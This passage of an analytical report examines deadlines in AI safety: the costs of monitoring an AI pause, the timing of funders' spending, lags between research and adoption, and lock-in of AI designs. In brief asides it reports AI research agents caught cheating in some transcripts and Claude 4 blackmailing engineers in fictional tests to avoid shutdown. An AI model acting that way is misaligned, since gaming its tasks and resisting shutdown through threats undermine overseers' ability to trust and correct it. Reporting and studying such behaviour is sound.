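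$$C\ge R+e^{-mw}(T-R),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m\ge\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R}.$$

As $w$ shrinks, the countries need more monitoring. But each country will pay at most $C-R$ for monitoring, because above that it would rather race. If one unit of monitoring costs each country $\eta$, then $m$ can be at most $(C-R)/\eta$.

In Gan's example, $C=2.5$, $R=1$, $T=3.2$ and $\eta=27$. The countries will then pay for at most 0.056 detections a month, which deters cheating only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. A review after that date cannot save the pause, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between them has not changed.

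| Change to the example | Last review that can save the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | Month 25.5 |
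| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

If research halved the cost of monitoring by month 18, the countries could keep the pause going for another year, which would also postpone the deadline for further research on cheaper monitoring. The same result in month 20 would come too late, because the countries would already have gone back to racing.

Evidence about the danger of AI could also move the date. In the example, both governments believe a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a study convinced them the risk was 50 per cent, racing would be less attractive and, by Gan's formulas, they would need only 4.9 months to respond. A review in month 24 could then succeed. But if the study put the risk above about 53 per cent, the agreement would collapse. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather let it win than join the race, so the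 threat to respond would no longer deter cheating.

These dates are illustrations, since Gan had no evidence of how much each country values being ahead. Gan also assumes that overtaking the other country is decisive even if the lead is temporary. In the example, the country that was ahead would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, so its rival would gain nothing by cheating if only that mattered. The basic point about timing depends less on the numbers. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, and the natural time to review it might be halfway through, in month 30. By Gan's figures, that would be almost a year too late unless monitoring had become much cheaper.

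## Do funders of AI safety work face real deadlines?

Unlike legislators, funders of AI safety research have no session that ends on a fixed date, and a funder that gives nothing this year still has its money next year. It has to choose how fast to spend in total, what to fund this year, and which organisations and skills to build for later. It can revise the first two choices every year, but building an organisation takes longer. The deadline for starting to build something is the date of the decisions it should influence, minus the time it takes to build. If a new testing laboratory needs two years to become useful, and its founder wants it to inform decisions in early 2029, she has to start by early 2027.

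### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to turn out well. Each year it can spend money on research, spend it on influence over AI developers, or invest it. If $M$ is its money, $R$ its stock of research, $r$ the rate of return, and $x_R$ and $x_I$ its yearly spending on research and influence, then with Cook's best guesses

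$$\dot M=rM-x_R-x_I,\qquad \dot R=x_R^{0.3}-0.03R,$$

where a dot means the change per year. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23 per cent more new research, so a sudden burst of spending is inefficient. About 3 per cent of the research goes out of date each year. Influence fades faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

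The chance $Q(t)$ that AGI goes well if it arrives at time $t$ depends on the research and influence the funder has by then. "Utility" in this model is the overall chance of success, with later successes counting slightly less:

$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-0.02t}\,dt.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the funder's AI timeline, and the 2 per cent discount mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

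| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were then spending at most about 3 per cent. But when Cook allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input, the best fixed rate was only 4 to 6 per cent. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeded 5 per cent, even with short timelines. A moderately wrong rate may also do little harm, since in most of Cook and Corlouer's cases the best schedule yields only 5 to 15 per cent more utility than spending just the investment returns.

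### What a better forecast is worth

Cook then used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by correcting its timelines. He compared a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). He reports in his summary that a funder gains 40 per cent in utility if it moves from near-certainty in medium timelines to near-certainty in short ones and changes its spending to match, and 20 per cent if it makes the reverse move.

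His worked example gives the opposite result. If timelines are short, using the right plan instead of one made for medium timelines raises utility from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20 per cent. If timelines are medium, using the right plan instead of one made for short timelines raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35 per cent. Cook also finds the largest gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, so the summary probably swaps the two figures. A larger gain for them would make sense, because a funder that has spent too much can't get the money back, while one that has saved too much can still spend it.

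In the model, a funder gains very little by changing its plan after a small change of opinion, such as moving from 40 to 60 per cent confidence in short timelines. It therefore has little reason to wait for a better forecast.

Forecast timelines have shortened considerably since 2022, when the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. Cook's short forecast had a median five years ahead. Ryan Greenblatt's median for fully automated AI research is March 2031, now a little over four years ahead, and the AI Futures Project expects a similar milestone in 2027. The milestones differ, but many forecasters' timelines are now at least as short as Cook's short forecast.

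Money that a funder plans to spend later may also disappear. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety, based on the total wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the next month.

The model leaves out several things that matter more now. In it, the funder's money grows only in proportion to what it already has, so no large new donors arrive; spending can't delay AGI; and AI progress doesn't speed up safety research. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research the funder doesn't pay for. If there is a lot of such research, the funder's own schedule matters less.

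### Investments that mature too late

Trevor Levin gives the example of a student considering a two-year master's degree. The degree is a mistake on his leverage-adjusted figures because the two years she would miss matter as much as the following eight. It would have to double her effectiveness to be worthwhile. A 40 per cent gain would be enough only if leverage before 2029 were less than 1.2 times leverage in the following years, and Levin puts it at 3 times.

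A shorter course could change the answer. If she could get the same benefit in one year, and the decisions before 2029 were spread evenly over 2027 and 2028, she would score 91 points with the course and 87 without it. Levin does not advise everyone against a master's, but he is on leave from his own and will probably not go back.

The same figures apply to a new organisation. If it starts in January 2027 and needs one year to become useful, 78 per cent of the adjusted decision importance is still to come when it is ready. Starting a year later reduces this to 56 per cent. If it needs two years, the same delay reduces the share only from 56 to 50 per cent, because it would miss the decisions before 2029 either way. Delay therefore does the most harm to projects that could only just be ready in time.

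Long timelines can also require an early start. Forethought gives the example of an AI safety community in China, which would be most useful if AI arrives late but would probably take a long time to build. If building it takes eight years and it has to be ready by 2035, the work must begin by 2027.

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a funder that builds up people, skills and trust and later uses them up in an intense effort. In all their results, the effort peaks after the most likely date for AGI. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this odd enough to wonder whether it refuted the model. The plan is reasonable if capacity grows fast and AGI may well come late, but it leaves the funder unprepared if AGI comes early.

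### New money from AI companies

Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 could bring charities far more money than funders had in 2022. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. A month later, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, using the public offering price. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give.

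| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Donors can start giving on these dates, but nothing obliges them to give then. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks AI's dangers and promise should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones. But he notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

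If founders' money became available in November 2027 and paid for an organisation that took two years to build, about half of the adjusted decision importance would remain when the organisation was ready. Existing funders can influence decisions made before then, so they have a reason to spend now even if they expect richer donors to follow.

The new money also depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers study. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny of AI. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent gave Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that funding might be worth much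 less after a crash. A crash might slow AI and postpone the important decisions, but then safety researchers would need salaries for longer.

### Too few people to spend it

More money helps only if someone can find good uses for it. In a scenario from *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), yearly funding for AI safety jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level. The field could use only $0.92 billion of it well that year and could not absorb the full amount until 2033. By then, donors would have built up a backlog of about $20 billion, and on Levin's figures, about two thirds of the adjusted decision importance would have passed.

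The field may be able to grow faster than it does in the scenario. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, reports that it committed $351 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 amount would be more than the whole field can use well in 2028 under the scenario. But some of these grants last several years, and committing money is easier than using it well.

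Coefficient's main constraint is staff time. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. With one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary grantmakers investigate for a month or two and then direct millions.

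Muehlhauser answered that some organisations could spend more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that others were waiting for a review. He expected the new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding people to start it, which takes much longer than judging applications. Coefficient had moved towards this work because of shorter timelines.

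The disagreement is partly about how much quality a funder should give up for speed. With a yearly hazard of 0.25, as in the earlier examples, a year's delay removes 22 per cent of a grant's expected value. A grant available now is therefore better than next year's alternative if it is at least 78 per cent as good. This supports Alexander on projects that a funder would only narrowly reject, but it doesn't support funding much worse or harmful ones.

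Coefficient has since moved closer to his position. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. The institute still has to hire people, and faster approval doesn't shorten the hiring.

### Which deadlines are real

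Coefficient's head of AI safety and biosecurity grants cites shorter timelines as a reason for urgency, but considers most of the organisation's work "worth doing even under long timelines". One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while others hedge across different dates. Coefficient also expects its grantees to benefit more from money now than from money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. That reason would hold to some extent even if transformative AI arrived late.

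The total rate of spending has no comparable deadline. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, reports that Coefficient's largest funder, Good Ventures, wants to spend its assets more quickly. Good Ventures can reverse that policy for any money it hasn't yet spent. Funders also get a second chance at most yearly grants, but not all. A grant for work on a bill is useless after the vote, and an organisation that runs out of money may lose staff it can't replace.

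New donors lose little by holding back some of their money if the field can't use it well yet, as long as they pay for the hiring and training that will let it use more. This is true even though they may feel they have to spend as soon as they can sell their shares. How much to hold back depends on what money can buy at the last moment. Cook and Corlouer consider a final six months in which everyone knows AGI is coming, and guess that doubling the research budget then would add less than 4 per cent to the research done. But in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest that spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable while AI is improving very fast. If donors can hire thousands of AI systems to do research, late money could buy much more than Cook and Corlouer assumed, provided the companies that own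 the models will sell the labour.

Anthropic's founders have not yet chosen who will receive their money, so research on which kinds of safety work succeed could still influence where tens of billions of dollars go. A one-year study starting in January 2027 would produce results soon after the founders become able to donate the last of their shares.

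## How long does safety research take to reach the people who decide?

A one-year study for Anthropic's founders would be ready in time for their largest gifts, but it wouldn't change where any money went until one of them had read, believed and acted on it. The time from starting a study to changing a decision consists of a reporting lag, while researchers do the work, and an uptake lag, while the work is published, noticed and put into practice.

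Researchers have measured these stages very unevenly. Individual papers often record how long the experiments took. Two large audits from September 2026 show how old AI models are when studies of them appear, but neither audit is about safety research. Citation counts give a rough idea of what gets noticed. For the last stage, when a company or government changes what it does, there are only examples.

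### Eight weeks of work and six months of waiting

One biology trial has unusually exact dates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

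Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The people with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), though chance could explain the difference. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and can't rule out a moderate effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

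The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. Writing it up took about three times as long as the laboratory work, not counting the months of planning and recruitment beforehand. The result came too late for a company deciding in August 2025 whether to release a model. It was in time for a decision about a 2026 model, but by then it was out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that the best models could do. They kept the study more current by giving participants new models as they came out, but GPT-5 arrived with two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left.

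AI may greatly shorten some kinds of research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of fixing the early model's faults. The best one closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

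Those tests cover only failures that someone has already learned to measure, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training. In the wider project, a monitor caught the AIs doing the research trying to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Someone still has to check such results before a company relies on them, so part of the time saved on experiments may go into review. AI can't do much to speed up a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, where people have to learn to handle a pipette and cells need days to grow.

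### Old models in new papers

If publishing takes half a year, a paper about an AI model will usually describe one that its maker has since improved on. Many papers are even further behind because the researchers never tested the best model available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a database of academic work for papers from 2022 to April 2026 and used an AI model to pick out 18,574 that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied areas.

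Gringras and Salahshoor compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150, but only the differences between scores are meaningful. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model the public could use at the time of testing. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

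The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. At the median, researchers were testing models almost a full generation old. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence, because only 18 per cent of the papers with a readable full text gave a testing date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing was done 180 days before publication (or when the model came out, if that was later). Hong and colleagues happened to publish exactly 180 days after testing, but other assumptions give very different results.

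| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption, only the 746 papers that state a test date | 3.52 |

The last two figures are close, which may mean that researchers typically finish testing about a year before publication. If so, they chose fairly up-to-date models, and most of the gap built up while they waited for journals to publish. But papers that state a date are unusual in other ways. They are more often medical, and the papers whose full text was available tend to be older, from years when the gap was smaller. The audit cannot show how much of the gap comes from slow publication and how much from researchers picking old or cheap models.

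By the time a paper is published, the gap is larger than any of these, because better models have come out since the test. The average gap at publication grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. The gap is often unclear from the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state conclusions about "AI" or language models in general when the researchers tested only particular models. An official who reads that AI struggles with legal reasoning may not learn that the tested model was two years old.

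This does not show that the findings are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models. They write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Some results will have expired, such as failures that newer models no longer make, but others will hold for any model trained in a similar way. If old models were the main reason for reports of failure, we would expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models, relative to the best at the time, than papers with positive conclusions. The audit found no clear difference.

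### Does careful work have to be out of date?

The most rigorous medical studies seem to involve the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, used records of 11,628 medical publications to calculate how old the newest model named in a study was when the study appeared. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. The model was 21 months old in the median randomised trial, compared with three months in the median preprint, a paper posted without waiting for peer review.

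Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model, not the length of the research. When they looked only at studies of model families still in development, the difference between trials and other studies disappeared. The trials differed because 62 per cent of them tested a family whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. They suggest that trials treat the model as a replaceable part, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues did.

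This explanation is less certain than it looks, because slow research and poor choice of model could both be at work. If a team chose ChatGPT when it was new and reported two years later, it would count as having chosen a discontinued model, even though the model became old during the trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also seem to date a family that is still in development by its recent releases, so a trial of an early GPT-4 can look current no matter how long it took. Half of the trials did not specify the version, and only 22 of them tested a family still in development.

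Relying on old models may harm safety research less than these figures suggest. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* collected 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and used an AI model to judge whether each main result depended on the most capable models of its day. Of the 477 the model could score, only 2.7 per cent did. For 64 per cent, older or smaller models, or no model at all, were enough.

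The need for advanced models varied with the type of work. None of the 43 theory papers depended on them, and nor did most of the work on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Tests of what models can do benefited most from strong ones. A long delay therefore does more damage to a study of whether AI can help someone build a weapon than to a proof about training methods. But a single AI model made these judgements, using a list of papers that other people had already selected as notable, and nobody has repeated the *Frontier Lag* audit for safety papers.

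### Being noticed and being believed

Safety research by people at the leading AI companies is more likely to be noticed. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* finds that researchers at these companies helped write 36 per cent of safety papers but 52 per cent of the most cited ones. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracked.

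Citations mostly record what other researchers have read, and they build up over years. An executive can act on a memo that nobody ever cites. A company can also keep its safety findings private to protect an advantage over rivals or avoid bad publicity. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that outside teams then have to guess what companies are doing and may repeat their work. When findings stay private, outsiders also can't tell when the company noticed a problem or how long it took to respond.

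Readers who notice a paper may still want someone else to check it before they act, and in safety research they could wait a long time. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none of them cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its main claim. The sample is small, and a new paper can hardly cite a replication of itself. Still, a regulator who insisted on independent confirmation, like the chemical regulator who wanted 95 per cent confidence, would often get nothing she could use.

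### From first paper to first use

We can date the first use of six well-known safety methods from the companies' own documents. The table compares each date with the publication date of the first paper to describe the method in its present form.

| Method | First paper | First confirmed use | Lag | Where it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, OpenAI | 4 years 7 months | OpenAI and DeepMind |
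| Training on written principles | December 2022 | May 2023, Anthropic | 5 months | Anthropic |
| Dangerous-capability tests | May 2023 | March 2023, OpenAI | Use came first | METR, working with companies |
| Published safety frameworks | September 2023 | September 2023, Anthropic | None | METR and Anthropic |
| Training models to reason about safety rules | December 2024 | December 2024, OpenAI | None | OpenAI |
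| Classifiers trained on written rules | January 2025 | May 2025, Anthropic | 4 months | Anthropic |

Learning from human feedback took by far the longest. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that language models trained this way had become the default in its service for developers, after more than a year of testing with customers. Most of the delay came from the lack of a product to apply the method to, rather than from reluctance. OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until June 2020, and customers were trying models trained with human feedback within about seven months of that.

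When the later methods were published, products that could use them already existed or were about to launch. Anthropic's paper on constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, appeared in December 2022. The company published the principles it used for Claude five months later, in May 2023, but Claude had been on sale since March, so the true lag may have been shorter. Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, at the end of January 2025 and used them to protect Claude Opus 4 in May.

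In two cases, the method was already in use when the first general paper about it appeared. The evaluation team that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in its March 2023 report on the model. Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the broader case for such tests two months later. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, on its o1 model before the model's release. It published the paper in the month of the full release.

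Safety frameworks came out of the same collaboration between METR and the companies. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and METR explained the idea a week later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found that three companies' frameworks all provided for testing capabilities, typically during training and before and after deployment, and for halting work if the safeguards were inadequate.

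All six methods began inside the company that first used them or among people already working with it. An outside academic without such connections can learn very little from these lags about how long a paper takes to reach the right executive.

The dates are also less certain than they look. Other researchers had trained programs on human feedback by 2009, and counting from then would add eight years to the longest lag. Sometimes two teams develop a method at the same time. Anthropic and Tan and colleagues (2025) were both studying a technique in which the training prompt openly asks for a bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it later, which Tan and colleagues named "inoculation prompting". A company can also hold back a paper until the product is ready, which makes the lag look like zero no matter how long the method went unused.

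A more serious problem is that the table contains only successes. Suppose researchers publish ten methods, and companies adopt two of them after a year and never adopt the other eight. A table of adopted methods would show a lag of one year. With the yearly hazard of 0.25 from the earlier examples, a study with that lag keeps 78 per cent of its value. But a researcher who doesn't know whether her method will be one of the two should expect it to keep only about 16 per cent. Recent methods add to the bias, because the table so far includes only the 2025 methods that were adopted quickly.

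The first use of a method also shows little about how widely or seriously companies use it. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, more than two years after the first one. Over half of them did so in 2025. According to the same update, companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because some lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company can adopt a framework years before letting it stop a release, if it ever does.

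A company can act quickly on a finding it asked for. During the 2024 American election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to find out when Claude might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to reliable sources, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. A banner is easy to add, though. When tests showed that Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safety training, but it first needed more research to find out what was causing the behaviour.

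Nobody has systematically measured the uptake of AI safety research. Doing so would mean sampling papers on the day they appear, including ones that will fail, and following each until a company or government uses it or several years have passed. The 521 contributions in *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* could serve as a starting list. Companies would also have to disclose which research they use, and they currently have little reason to.

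### Evidence on a regulator's desk

American federal agencies leave a better public record. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit comments, and most are public. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 2,664 substantial comments on AI from 40 such proceedings, known as dockets, and extracted the evidence they cited.

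Of 4,451 citations to research, 42 per cent were to preprints and the rest to peer-reviewed work. Fewer than half of the preprints had been peer reviewed by the time of the study, though some of the others were recent and may still be. People who want to influence AI rules evidently don't wait for journals, so peer review need not add months or years to the time research takes to reach a regulator. In comments of equal length, universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

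Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to the agencies, and they say they do not know what effect it had. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Someone may also cite a paper to support a position she already held, in which case the research did not change even her own mind.

An agency's own citations are weak evidence of influence as well. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Citations can also understate influence, since an official may take an idea from a briefing and never cite the paper behind it.

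Tran and colleagues also did not report how much time passed between a paper's appearance and its citation in the comments. The only evidence on timing comes from single cases, such as the California report, which legislators used in a new version of SB 53 within three weeks. The governor had asked for that report, so three weeks is probably close to the fastest that research can reach legislators.

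### Medicine's seventeen years

People who write about slow uptake often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), in which Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren estimated that it takes 17 years to turn 14 per cent of original research to the benefit of patients. They got there by adding up averages from different sources:

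| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Submission to acceptance | 0.5 |
| Acceptance to publication | 0.6 |
| Publication to entry in databases | 0.3 |
| Databases to reviews and textbooks | 6.3 |
| Reviews and textbooks to use in practice | 9.3 |

Publishing accounts for less than a year and a half of the total. The last figure is based on nine procedures, including flu vaccination and breast cancer screening. Their use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year since the main study of each. At that rate, it would take 15.6 years to reach half of eligible patients, and subtracting the 6.3 years for reviews leaves 9.3. The calculation assumes steady growth from zero, and there is no strong reason for using 50 per cent as the endpoint. If Balas and Boren had chosen 25 per cent, the total would have been about nine years.

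The 17-year average is counted from a paper's submission, so it leaves out the time spent on the research itself. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011), Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed studies of such lags and found that researchers had used different start and end points, which makes their results hard to compare. The average also hides how much the lags vary. Some treatments spread within months, while hospitals were still using another after the NICE-SUGAR trial had found it harmful.

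In the table of AI methods, the lag ends when one company first uses a method. If the medical lag ended at the first hospital to use a finding, it would be far shorter than 17 years. Thousands of doctors also have to change their habits one at a time, whereas an AI company can change a model for all its users at once. But a patient whose doctor ignores a finding can see another doctor, while a safety researcher whose work matters to only three or four companies has few other places to take it if one of them ignores it.

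The unmeasured stage, uptake, can affect a study's value more than all the others. Suppose a study takes eight months from the first experiment to the finished paper, as Hong and colleagues' did, and the yearly hazard is again 0.25. If a company acts on it at once, the study keeps 85 per cent of its value. It keeps 27 per cent if uptake takes as long as it did for learning from human feedback, and about 1 per cent if uptake takes 17 years, as in medicine. Finishing the study in four months instead of eight would raise the 27 per cent only to 29 per cent.

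The time safety research takes to reach decision-makers may depend on whether the researcher works inside or outside a company, and on whether she writes for a journal or for an official who has asked a question. The missing measurements of this delay would be most useful for making those choices.

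## What is research on alternative AI designs worth once one design dominates?

Research on an alternative AI design may come too late because of technical lock-in, a state in which moving from the dominant design to another has become very costly. Nearly all leading models today share one design, in which a developer trains a large language model to predict text, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for good answers and finished tasks. A company can add a new safety test to its next model within weeks, but adopting a different kind of AI could mean replacing its data, its software and much of what its engineers know.

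### How a design becomes hard to replace

Economists trace lock-in to increasing returns, which occur when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can then commit an economy to an inferior technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily move the economy off it.

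A small example shows how this creates a deadline for research. Suppose developers choose between designs A and B, one after another. Each developer is equally likely to prefer A by 10 units of value or B by 10, and every earlier adoption of a design makes it worth 1 unit more to everyone. Once A leads by 11 adoptions, even developers who prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. On average it takes 121 choices for one design to get that far ahead, and either may win.

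Now suppose A is ahead when researchers show that B is safer, and that every developer values the extra safety at 20 units.

| A's lead when the finding arrives | Chance that B takes over |
|---|---|
| 9 or less | 100% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 27% |
| 31 or more | 0% |

A design can therefore still be replaced for a short time after it becomes dominant. Once A leads by 11, everyone chooses it, and after only twenty more adoptions, B can no longer replace it. A subsidy for B would have the same effect as the finding, and would also have to grow with A's lead.

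AI has only a few leading developers, and they choose a design again with each new model, so one company's change of mind matters much more than in this example. They may also value safety less than the public does.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard to explain where increasing returns come from. Typists learned the layout that offices had, offices bought the layout that typists knew, and retraining was expensive. Similarly, *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

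Language models also benefit from these effects. Their sales fund more research on language models. Engineers learn how to rescue large training runs that are failing, and much of that skill might be useless for another design. Customers build products around models that follow written instructions and carry out tasks. Even safety research adds to the lead, because tests and monitoring tools made for language models may not work on other designs.

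Chips can also favour one design. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. She argues that specialised chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. If manufacturers optimise chips for Transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word.

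This obstacle is smaller for alternatives that can use the same chips. One is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train Scientist AI's main components. Similarly, long computing contracts are an obstacle only to designs that can't use the computers a company has already agreed to pay for.

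Past investment also favours the dominant design, because a company that owns a working model pays only to run and improve it but would have to develop an alternative from scratch. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users stay with an old technology unless the discounted gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. They may stay even if everyone would be better off switching together, because nobody gains by switching alone.

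### Calculating the value of an alternative

Research on an alternative design can help in two ways. It can produce a replacement that companies adopt, or it can produce findings that carry over to the dominant design. If $L$ is again the total lag, its expected value is

$$V=S_d(L)\times a\times G+S_f(L)\times F.$$

$S_d(L)$ is the probability that the choice of design is still open when the results arrive, $a$ is the chance that companies would then adopt the alternative, and $G$ is the safety gained if they do. $F$ is the value of the findings that carry over, and $S_f(L)$ is the probability that they arrive in time to be used.

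Suppose the alternative design would bring a safety gain of 200, twenty times the value of the better study in the earlier examples, but has only a 5 per cent chance of adoption. The hazard of the design choice closing is 0.25 per year. The findings that carry over are worth 4, and their hazard is only 0.10 per year because developers can use them in one model after another.

| Total lag | Choice still open | Value as a replacement | Value of carried-over findings | Total |
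|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 78% | 7.8 | 3.6 | 11.4 |
| 3 years | 47% | 4.7 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 5 years | 29% | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
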